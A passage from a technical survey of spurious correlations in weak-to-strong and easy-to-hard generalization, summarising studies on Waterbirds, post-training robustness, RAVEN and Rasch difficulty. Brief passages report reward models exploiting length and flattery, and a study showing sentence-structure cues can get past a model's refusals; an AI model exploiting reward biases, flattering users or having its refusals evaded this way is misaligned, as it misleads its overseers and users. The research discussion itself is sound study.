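McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 new HANS-style examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT and ESIM scored 100%, after rounding, on cases where the rules fail. To check whether the models had memorised the templates, the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out, and the results were mixed. One omitted template had a passive first sentence that did imply the second. BERT's accuracy on it fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the passive sentences left in the added data were all examples of non-implication, so BERT learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-implication.

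### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Making a network larger can increase its error on the group of examples it handles worst, even though a large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions to a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using data with small *minority groups*, in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. They reweighted the training objective so that each group counted equally regardless of its size.

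One task was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test examples in the worst group. As the networks grew wider, their training error fell to zero and their average test error also fell, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data had one below 42.4%.

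Sagawa and colleagues propose an explanation based on memorisation. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the exceptions to it, while a model that uses the core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the model will use the spurious feature when exceptions are rare and the core feature is noisy. In the 10,000-input example, following the cue leaves 200 covered inputs to memorise, while a core rule that is right 90% of the time leaves 400.

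They prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features. Each example has its own noise pattern, so the model can put weight on that pattern to correct one prediction while barely affecting the others. When such a model can fit all the data, training selects the solution with the smallest total squared weight ‖*w*‖². Under the theorem's conditions, there is a solution that ignores the core feature with

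$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}$$

and every solution that ignores the spurious feature has

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *n*ₘᵢₙ the number of exceptions, *σ*² the scale of the noise features, and the *γ*s are constants. The first bound grows with the exceptions and the second with the whole training set. When exceptions are rare enough, the solution that uses the spurious feature is smaller. Reweighting doesn't help, because it leaves the smallest solution unchanged once the model can fit everything.

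Simulations support this account. Larger models did better on the worst group when the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the spurious feature with noise. On the celebrity photographs, randomly discarding examples until the groups were equal left 3.4% of the data, but a large network trained on what remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, slightly lower than the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

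Memorisation also makes a shortcut harder to notice. A student that follows the cue and memorises the 200 exceptions gets all 4,000 covered inputs right, but still only half of the uncovered ones.

Without reweighting, worst-group error was high for small and large models alike, so these results don't show that scale always makes shortcuts worse. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can reduce error on data like the training data, so choosing a model by its ordinary test score may favour one that uses the shortcut.

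Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models resisted spurious correlations better because they generalized from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Losing counterexamples during labelling is therefore especially harmful.

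### Tests on recent models

Evidence from language models after *post-training*, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is more mixed. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by three methods. Supervised finetuning (SFT) imitates good answers, DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and KTO also learns from preferences. The table shows some of their results, as mean accuracy in percent across the three model sizes, for 10% and 90% of examples affected.

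| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a document; the chosen reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions on a document; answers lie in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a document; good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic; good solutions contain a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
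| Arithmetic; answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

The small changes for dates and common words are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because accuracy may not show that the model learned the pattern. An answer with a needless date can still be correct, whereas a classifier that follows a spurious feature gives wrong answers when the feature points to the wrong label. The largest drop, for "no answer", has a simpler explanation than a spurious feature in the input. The model may have learned to give the reply that was most common in its training.

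Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. With "no answer" and SFT, the largest model dropped the most, from 47.2% to 7.0%. With KTO, it lost about 3 percentage points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost nearly 23.

Other tests still find that models clearly rely on spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns from real-world tasks to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and reported that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Finetuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns absent from those examples but somewhat reduced overall performance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate sentence structures with subject areas, and that people can use this association to get around a model's refusals. The study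 did not test reasoning models, and its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because the researchers could not confirm those models' training data.

*Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses language models to predict how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, found much less reliance on shortcuts. It tested for reliance by removing or altering a shortcut feature and counting how often the predicted label changed. On one data set, the label almost never changed when training had updated only the model's final layer and not its pretrained representation. Changes were somewhat more common when the whole model had been trained, and on a second data set one such model changed its label in 11% of cases. This fits the idea that pretraining can protect against shortcuts, but such a test covers only the shortcuts that researchers think to remove.

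For reward models, answer length is only partly spurious. Longer answers often get higher scores, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of this correlation is legitimate because longer answers can contain more information. A reward model that ignored length completely might therefore lose something useful. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) shows that a reward model can avoid depending strongly on length, at least in mathematical reasoning, where its model gave nearly the same average score to answers of every length.

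Spurious features in reward models can also be linked to one another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a detector trained to recognise length exploitation also recognised flattery of the user, and one trained on flattery also recognised length exploitation. A model trained to exploit only one of these biases also exploited the other more.

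## Minority groups in weak-to-strong training

When the weak supervisor is itself a trained model, a student can acquire a shortcut in two ways. The inputs it trains on may contain too few exceptions to the shortcut, as in the examples so far. The supervisor may also have learned the shortcut from its own training data, in which case its pseudolabels pass it on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study the two together. They describe each data set by its share of minority inputs, the exceptions to the spurious correlation:

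- *η*ₗ is the share in the labelled data that trains the weak supervisor.
- *η*ᵤ is the share in the unlabelled data, which the supervisor labels and the student trains on.
- *η*ₜ is the share in the test data. A value of 0.5 counts both groups equally, and a value of 1 tests the minority alone.

In the original training set of Waterbirds, the exceptions are 56 waterbirds over land and 184 landbirds over water. They make up 5% of each class, so a supervisor trained on this set has *η*ₗ = 0.05. If the student then gets new pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, *η*ᵤ is 0.5.

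Liu and colleagues found that the balanced pictures usually make the student worse, even though they contain many exceptions to the background rule.

### What each model has to estimate

The theory concerns regression, where the label is a number, because the errors can then be calculated exactly. Each input has *d* core features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. Each input also has group features, whose average differs between the majority and the minority. In the paper's example of telling cows from camels, the core features describe the animal, and the group features describe whether the background is typical for it.

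Both models' inputs include the core features and the product of every core feature with each of the model's group features. The models could therefore give leg shape more weight on a typical background than on an unusual one. The true rule doesn't depend on these products, so their correct weights are all zero. But a model trained on a limited number of noisy labels will give them small accidental weights. The weak supervisor usually has more group features than the student, and never fewer, so it usually has more of these weights that can be wrong.

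Suppose the supervisor uses *p* − 1 group features and learns from *n* labels. It then has *pd* weights to estimate. As *d* and *n* grow in proportion, its expected squared error, not counting the noise in the test labels, approaches

$$R_{\text{supervisor}} = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\left(p + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_l)^2\,\|a\|^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of the label noise, *a* is the gap between the two groups' averages in the supervisor's group features, and *τ*² is the variance of those features within a group. The *p* accounts for the error from estimating that many weights from noisy labels, and the fraction accounts for the error from testing on a different mix of groups. The supervisor is most reliable on the mix it trained on, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data.

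The student learns from *N* pseudolabels, and its error approaches

$$R_{\text{student}} = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\left(1+\kappa + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_l)\,a+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,b\|^2}{\tau^2}\right) + E_N$$

where *κ* measures how far the two models' group features overlap, and *b* is the part of the student's gap between the groups that the supervisor's features also capture. The terms have these meanings:

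- **1 + *κ*** takes the place of *p* and is never larger. The student can copy the supervisor's accidental weights only through group features that the two share. The noise in the others averages out.
- **(*η*ᵤ − *η*ₗ)*a*** comes from the supervisor's errors on the unlabelled data, which grow when that data has a different mix from the supervisor's own.
- **(*η*ₜ − *η*ᵤ)*b*** comes from the student's extrapolation from its training mix to the test mix.
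- ***E*ₙ** is the cost of having a finite number of pseudolabels. It is small when *N* is much larger than *d*.

If the two training mixes match, the term with *a* disappears from the student's error, and the remaining error is no larger than the supervisor's. So with enough pseudolabels, the student always outperforms its supervisor, and the gain is largest when their group features have the least in common.

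With no overlap, *b* and *κ* are both zero, and the student's error no longer depends on the test mix. The student is equally accurate on both groups, even if its supervisor was not, but its error can still be large. It cannot represent a mistake that the supervisor makes on only one group, so it learns the average of the supervisor's mistakes over the unlabelled data. That average gets worse as the unlabelled data moves further from the mix the supervisor was trained on.

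### When a mismatch removes the gain

Liu and colleagues give an example with *η*ₗ = 0.4, *η*ᵤ = 0.1 and *η*ₜ = 0.5, no overlap between the group features, and plenty of pseudolabels. Let *m* = ‖*a*‖²/*τ*², the squared separation between the groups relative to their variance. The supervisor's bracket is *p* + 0.01*m* and the student's is 1 + 0.09*m*, so the weak-to-strong gain is proportional to

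$$p - 1 - 0.08\,m$$

The expression becomes negative once *m* exceeds 12.5(*p* − 1). For a supervisor with two group features (*p* = 3), the threshold is 25. At *m* = 40, the expression equals −1.2, and the student is worse than its supervisor no matter how many pseudolabels it receives. If the unlabelled data had the supervisor's share of 0.4, the expression would be +2.4.

The threshold is less certain than the direction of the effect. The paper defines the group features as a mixture of two groups, whose average square along the line separating the groups is *τ*² + *η*‖*a*‖², but the proof uses *τ*² + *η*²‖*a*‖². With the mixture's value, the gain in this example stays positive at every separation, provided pseudolabels are plentiful. If the student's group features carry no information about the group, for instance, the expression becomes *p* − 1 − 0.07*m*/(1 + 0.24*m*). The subtracted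 fraction never exceeds 0.3 and *p* − 1 is at least 1, so the mismatch still reduces the gain in this case but can't eliminate it.

The theory also leaves out much of what makes shortcuts easy to learn. In this model, the background never predicts the label by itself, and a supervisor with unlimited labels would learn the true rule whatever its minority share. All the errors come from estimating too many weights with too little data. In a talk on this work, *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei distinguishes students that have knowledge their supervisor lacks from students that use the same knowledge more efficiently. The theory covers only the second kind. Lei places the expansion theory of Lang and colleagues with the explanations based on new knowledge, so the two theories give different reasons for a student's success.

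### Tests on pictures

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on four image classification tasks. They paired five pretrained networks in all ten possible ways, with the less accurate network of each pair as the supervisor. They froze the networks and trained only the final classification layer.

The supervisor trained on balanced data (*η*ₗ = 0.5) in one series of experiments and on data with the original, very small minority share in the other. Within each series, the researchers varied the minority share of the unlabelled data but kept the amount of data fixed. The table shows how many of the ten pairs moved in the predicted direction, first for average accuracy and then for worst-group accuracy. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

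| Data set | Spurious correlation | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose with more minority inputs | Biased supervisor: gain fell with more minority inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 5% | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender in portraits | 0.5% | 10, 9 | 8, 7 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 9, 10 | 8, 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object and background | 0% | 7, – | 9, – |

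The results for the balanced supervisor fit the usual view that exceptions to a shortcut help. With a biased supervisor, the average gain across pairs was positive on all four tasks when the unlabelled data was as skewed as the supervisor's, but it shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. The supervisor stays the same within a series, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. On each task, between one and three of the ten pairs showed the opposite effect.

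A likely reason is that a counterexample helps only if its label is right. Suppose a biased supervisor mislabels 5% of majority pictures and 40% of minority pictures. If 5% of the unlabelled pictures belong to the minority, about 7% of the pseudolabels are wrong. If half belong to the minority, 22.5% are wrong. Most of the added wrong labels also match the background, so the student learns from them the rule that the balanced pictures were supposed to discourage.

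As in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor labels every input that the student trains on, so a rare group is usually only a stand-in for an uncovered one. The exception is the balanced-supervisor case with *η*ᵤ = 0, where the minority is uncovered. There the student trains only on pictures in which bird and background match, using pseudolabels from a supervisor that has seen both matching and conflicting pictures, and the test includes both. On Waterbirds, all ten students gained more over their supervisor when the unlabelled data was half minority than when it had none. But the researchers chose which group to leave out, whereas a real supervisor's gaps would depend on where it is unsure.

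It is also unclear how far the results carry over to language models, or to students whose whole network is trained. With a frozen network, training can only reweight existing features and can't add new ones to replace a spurious one.

### Retraining on confident inputs

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for mismatched data that needs no group labels during training. After the student has trained on the pseudolabels in the ordinary way, they keep only the inputs on which it is most confident and train it again on those. The second round uses the original pseudolabels but a different training objective, *generalized cross-entropy*:

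$$L = \frac{1-P^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *P* is the probability that the student gives to the pseudolabel and *q* lies between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes hardest on the examples where the student disagrees most with the label. A larger *q* weakens that push by a factor of *P*^*q*. With *q* = 0.7, an example whose pseudolabel the student considers 10% likely has a fifth of its usual influence, and one that the student considers 90% likely keeps 93%. Wrong pseudolabels therefore matter less, as long as the student already doubts them.

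The next table shows the mean improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training. The figures are relative percentages, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

| Data set | Balanced supervisor, skewed unlabelled data: average | Worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced unlabelled data: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
| BFFHQ | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
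| BG-COCO | 10.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2 | – | 11.2 | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of task, setting and model pair. In the other three, it fell by between 1.4% and 3.5%. All three had a biased supervisor and involved the same network, a masked autoencoder (MAE). The worst-group gain on Waterbirds was very large, but no other task had a gain of that size, so it is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves.

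The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time. With a biased supervisor, selecting confident inputs added between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points to average accuracy across the four tasks, and the new objective added at most 1 point. With a balanced supervisor, both parts contributed noticeably on most tasks.

Selection matters so much with a biased supervisor partly because it discards the minority group. In the examples Liu and colleagues plot, the inputs on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct pseudolabels. Selection therefore skews the balanced data back toward the supervisor's own mix.

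When a supervisor labels everything correctly, a confidence filter like this one discards useful counterexamples. Here many of them carry the wrong label, and the student's worst-group accuracy improves without them. Leaving a group uncovered and relying on the student's representation can be better than covering the group with biased labels. But this works only if the representation already contains the core feature in a form that training on majority examples can elicit, and the method includes no check for this.

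A user of the method also has to choose how many inputs to keep and a value for *q*. Liu and colleagues chose both by grid search. Where they used separate validation pictures, they took them from a test set they had balanced by group, which a user who doesn't know the spurious feature could not build. When the supervisor was biased, they also limited the search to keeping at most 60% of the inputs, which assumes some knowledge of whether the supervisor is biased.

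Liu and colleagues compared their remedy with an older method, the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to weak-to-strong training. The older method achieved much of the same worst-group improvement on Waterbirds. With a biased supervisor, the remedy's relative gain in worst-group accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points larger than the confidence term's. By subtraction, the confidence term improved worst-group accuracy by about 29%. Its effect on average accuracy was only about 2%.

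### Fixed and revised pseudolabels

These results seem to conflict with *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, in which self-training on unlabelled data without the spurious correlation usually improved a biased classifier. When hair colour perfectly predicted gender in the labelled celebrity photographs, self-training on photographs without that correlation raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. On coloured digits whose colour matched the class 95% of the time, accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. In another test on the digits, which started with a less accurate classifier, accuracy fell to 67%.

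The mechanism there depends on confidence. The classifier gives each input a score *s*, whose sign is the predicted class, and training minimizes exp(−|*s*|), which is small when the score is far from zero in either direction. Suppose the core feature contributes a score of 3 and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 at random. Without the spurious feature, the loss is exp(−3), or 0.050. With it, the score is either 2 or 4, and the average loss is (exp(−2) + exp(−4))/2, or 0.077. Training can therefore reduce the loss by putting less weight on the spurious feature.

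If the core feature contributes nothing, the loss is 1 without the spurious feature and 0.37 with it, so training instead increases the spurious feature's weight. The outcome depends on which kind of input dominates.

This is why the paper's main theorem requires a starting classifier that is reasonably accurate and does not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. It also requires the core feature's values to form well-separated but smoothly spread clusters. Good accuracy alone would not be enough, because if most inputs already have extremely confident scores, they barely change the weights, and a few uncertain inputs can increase the reliance on the spurious feature.

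The two papers conflict partly because they make different comparisons. The self-training paper compares one classifier before and after training on the new data, while Liu and colleagues compare students trained on different mixes of data. A student trained on balanced data could outperform its biased supervisor and still do worse than if it had been trained on skewed data.

The remaining difference may come from how long a wrong pseudolabel lasts, although this is an inference from two quite different experiments. In Liu and colleagues' basic procedure, the supervisor labels each input once. If it labels a landbird over water as a waterbird, the student must either copy that mistake or be penalized for the rest of training. In the self-training theory, the classifier relabels the data after every gradient step. If the weight on the background falls a little, some wrong labels change, and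 the next step trains on better ones.

Two findings support this explanation. The self-training paper found that, for the same computing time, frequent relabelling could lead to better accuracy than long training between rounds. The confidence term from Burns and colleagues lets the student's own predictions partly replace the pseudolabels. It improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 29% with a biased supervisor and balanced data, compared with about 6% with a balanced supervisor and skewed data.

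But other differences could explain the results. The self-trained classifier starts from its own earlier solution, whereas the student's final layer learns from a separate, weaker model. On the celebrity photographs, the classifier also continued to train on the correctly labelled source data. Liu and colleagues' remedy achieved slightly more than the confidence term while keeping the original pseudolabels, so revising them is not the only way to limit the harm. A cleaner test would train the same student from the same weights on the same balanced data, and vary only whether its labels can change.

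Even if the explanation is right, revising labels would not be safe in general. The digits on which accuracy fell to 67% also had revised labels, and this kind of repetition causes the confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues studied. Revision probably helps when the student's predictions on the minority are better than the supervisor's, but a user without true labels cannot check this directly.

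### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

A change in the minority share is a mild form of distribution shift, since the supervisor has usually seen some inputs from both groups. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested unlabelled data from a different source than the supervisor's training data in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. In their main image experiments, AlexNet, an old image network, supervised DINO, a much stronger pretrained one. The table shows accuracy in percent. The ceiling is the strong network's accuracy after training on true labels.

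| Data set | Change from supervisor's training data | Supervisor | Student | Student trained with RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17, tissue samples | New hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Different time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

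Without a shift, the student recovered about 61% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. With a shift, it recovered very little, and on the satellite images it did slightly worse than its supervisor. When Jeon and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures in 19 ways, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. The ceilings show that the strong network's features were good enough for these tasks, so it was the labels that held the student back.

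Students did better on text, outperforming their supervisors in all five experiments with a shift, which involved product reviews by new reviewers and medical exam questions from another country. Some of these gains were tiny, however. In one medical experiment, the student recovered 18% of the gap, but this was only a rise from 25.7% to 26.0%.

On preference data, the student learned from harmlessness examples labelled by a supervisor trained only on helpfulness. It recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the supervisor had also learned from harmlessness data. But the student had three times as many training examples with the helpfulness-only supervisor, so the similar results may not mean that it was robust to the shift.

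The RAVEN method relies on the observation that supervisors trained in the same way differ much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. It trains several supervisors from different random starting points and uses a weighted average of their predictions as the pseudolabel. The student first trains on the inputs on which all the supervisors agree, with each supervisor weighted equally. Training then adjusts both the student and the weights so that they fit each other as closely as possible.

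The early phase guards against a shortcut in which a barely trained student reduces its training loss simply by favouring whichever supervisor already resembles it. In most cases, the student ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any true labels.

With three supervisors, RAVEN recovered an average of 16% of the gap across the three shifted image tasks, compared with 2% for ordinary training and 10% for simply averaging the supervisors. So a good part of the improvement came from averaging, and most of the gap remained.

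RAVEN is also a doubtful remedy for spurious features. It can change a pseudolabel only by shifting weight between supervisors, and in the main experiments the supervisors differed only in their random starting points. If they all learned to sort birds by background, they would probably agree on the wrong label for many landbirds over water, and no choice of weights could correct it. The inputs they agreed on would also seem the easiest, so the student would train on those errors first. Jeon and colleagues found that RAVEN still beat the other methods when the supervisors had different architectures or learned from different hospitals, cameras or periods. Supervisors trained on different sources are less likely to share a cue found in only one source, but they could still share one found in all of them.

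## Hard cases labelled by their resemblance to easy ones

A weak supervisor often skips an input because it is hard. A teacher, for instance, can mark school exercises but not research mathematics. The covered inputs are then mostly easy and the uncovered ones mostly hard, so coverage has to expand from easy inputs to hard ones. A student can do this by learning what makes an answer right, or by judging how closely a hard input resembles the easy ones.

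### A familiar proof with a false step

The textbook proof that √2 is irrational starts by assuming that √2 equals a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms. Then *p*² = 2*q*², so 2 divides *p*², and therefore 2 divides *p*. Writing *p* = 2*k* gives *q*² = 2*k*², so 2 also divides *q*, and the fraction was not in lowest terms. The same argument works for √3 and √5.

The argument contains a false step when 8 replaces 2. It is still true that 8 divides *p*², but it doesn't follow that 8 divides *p*. For example, 8 divides 4² = 16 but does not divide 4. The step works for 2, 3 and 5 because they are prime. Every line of the faulty proof has the same form as in the correct ones. Its conclusion that √8 is irrational is also true, so checking the conclusion would not reveal the mistake.

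Suppose a weak supervisor marks the proofs for √2, √3 and √5 as correct and a few muddled attempts as incorrect. A student could fit these labels by checking each step, or by accepting anything that looks like the textbook proof. The two rules disagree on the proof for √8. If a graph linked proofs by similarity of wording, the √8 proof would have strong links only to correct proofs, so it would be labelled correct too.

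People often find a problem easy because they recognise a familiar pattern that gives the right answer. Some hard problems are hard because the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer, so a supervisor who skips them leaves out the exceptions, like the landbirds over water.

### Early evidence for easy-to-hard generalization

The first large tests on language models were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy questions with answers and tested them on hard ones. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In most experiments they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and in others they trained on 160 examples. They measured success by the *supervision gap recovered*, or SGR:

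$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are accuracy on hard questions with easy examples, with hard examples and with no examples. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. The table shows results with examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
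|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the first estimate is precise. The others have wide intervals partly because the denominator is small. On the high-school and college questions together, for example, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, which left little gap to recover. An SGR near 100% means only that hard examples would not have helped the model more, and the model may still be unable to answer the hard questions.

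Transfer weakened when Hase and colleagues widened the difficulty gap between the training examples and the test questions. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this depends little on the examples' difficulty. They could not check whether the test questions were in the model's pretraining data, so some answers might come from memory.

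They also found that easy labels can be better than hard ones if the hard ones contain more mistakes. When the error rate was twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones, training on easy data was better once the error rate for easy questions reached about 10%. This fits the results on biased supervisors, where leaving a group uncovered could be better than labelling it badly.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They provided solutions for levels 1–3 but only the questions for levels 4–5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They trained reward models, some of which score each step of a solution, and used them to choose among a generator's attempts or to train the generator by reinforcement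 learning.

The 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on the test set, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. The accuracies by difficulty are less impressive. The table gives them in percent for two sources of training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, imitation of easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
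| The same, then reinforcement learning on all questions | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, imitation of easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all questions | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, imitation of solutions at all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

Most of the improvement came on problems similar to those that had solutions. By rough arithmetic, reinforcement learning added about seven correct answers on some 260 hard problems in the first case and three in the second. But imitating solutions to hard problems didn't help with hard problems either, so the model may have been too weak for them.

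The reward models were more useful for choosing among attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5%. Sun and colleagues found that weighting a vote by the reward model's scores beat both an unweighted vote, especially on hard problems, and taking the single highest-scoring attempt. They suspect that taking the top attempt is vulnerable to errors in the reward model, since a wrong attempt that happens to look good can score highest among many. A proof like the one for √8 could score highest this way, though they did not test such cases.

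### Ten levels of difficulty

Both studies mostly compared two or three broad levels of difficulty as people judge it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead ranked questions by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker *j* an ability *θ*ⱼ and each question *i* a difficulty *β*ᵢ:

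$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. Fitting all the answers together gives each question a difficulty that takes into account which models got it right.

The answers came from a public leaderboard, which had results for 4,354 to 5,870 models on each data set. Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six data sets, which covered science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and divided each set into ten bins of equal size. They finetuned seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The baseline was each model's *zero-shot* accuracy, its accuracy before this training and without examples in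 the prompt.

Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap grew, in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but performance fell quickly from the middle of the range upwards. At large gaps, accuracy sometimes dropped below the zero-shot baseline. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones.

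The pattern varied across datasets and models. Training on any bin barely changed accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions that Hase and colleagues also used. On arithmetic word problems, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

These results don't directly contradict a high SGR. Kordi and colleagues compared finetuned models with the same models before finetuning, while Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones. If neither kind of training helps much with hard questions, the gain over zero-shot is small but the SGR can still be high. The Qwen and Llama models had also already learned to follow instructions, so finetuning had less room to improve them and was more likely to harm them. On competition mathematics, for example, finetuning on the supplied solutions made every model worse, and the researchers had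 to use correct solutions written by the models instead.

Some of the bins were also very small. MuSR, the smallest of the six data sets, has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin. Kordi and colleagues left two other data sets out of their main results because models learned little from bins of fewer than 55 examples. The fall in transfer on the larger data sets is therefore better evidence than the absence of transfer on MuSR. Kordi and colleagues also did not test mixtures of bins, which would be closer to what most developers use.

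### What is easy for people and for models

The Rasch difficulties were only weakly related to human measures of difficulty. In most data sets, their correlation with school grade, expert ratings or question length was close to zero. The two highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in competition mathematics and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in arithmetic word problems. Neither relationship held in other data sets. For example, the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08 in competition mathematics.

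One third-grade science question in the hardest bin asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Three large models listed in the paper all got it wrong. The easiest bin includes a college question that asks what type of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. The answer is a transferase.

The enzyme question suggests one reason for the mismatch. School grade mostly reflects when people learn something, but a language model is trained on material from every grade, so an advanced term may be no harder for it than a basic one. Models can also struggle with tasks that people find trivial, such as counting. And if thousands of models miss a simple question, it may contain a cue that leads them to the wrong answer, but the difficulty score can't show whether it does.

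The low correlations may exaggerate the mismatch in some cases. The competition problems all came from the hardest of the five official levels, and correlations tend to shrink when a data set covers only part of the range. But Hase and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty also disagree with one another.

If a person picks training questions that people find easy, the set will probably include many that models find hard. The gap between easy and hard data in the early studies may therefore have been smaller than their labels suggest, and Kordi and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the more optimistic results. A small model that keeps only its most confident labels would more likely produce a set that is easy for models, leaving the kind of gap that weakened transfer in the ten-bin experiment.

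A developer who can check only some questions could choose a set of them that is spread across model difficulty, because their answers are known. The Rasch model can't be fitted to the uncovered questions without knowing which answers were right, so the developer can't tell how far they are in difficulty from the covered ones.

### Resemblance or lack of ability

A model that transfers less well to hard questions may have learned the right method but been unable to carry it out. Weaker transfer alone therefore does not show that the model labelled hard questions by their resemblance to easy ones.

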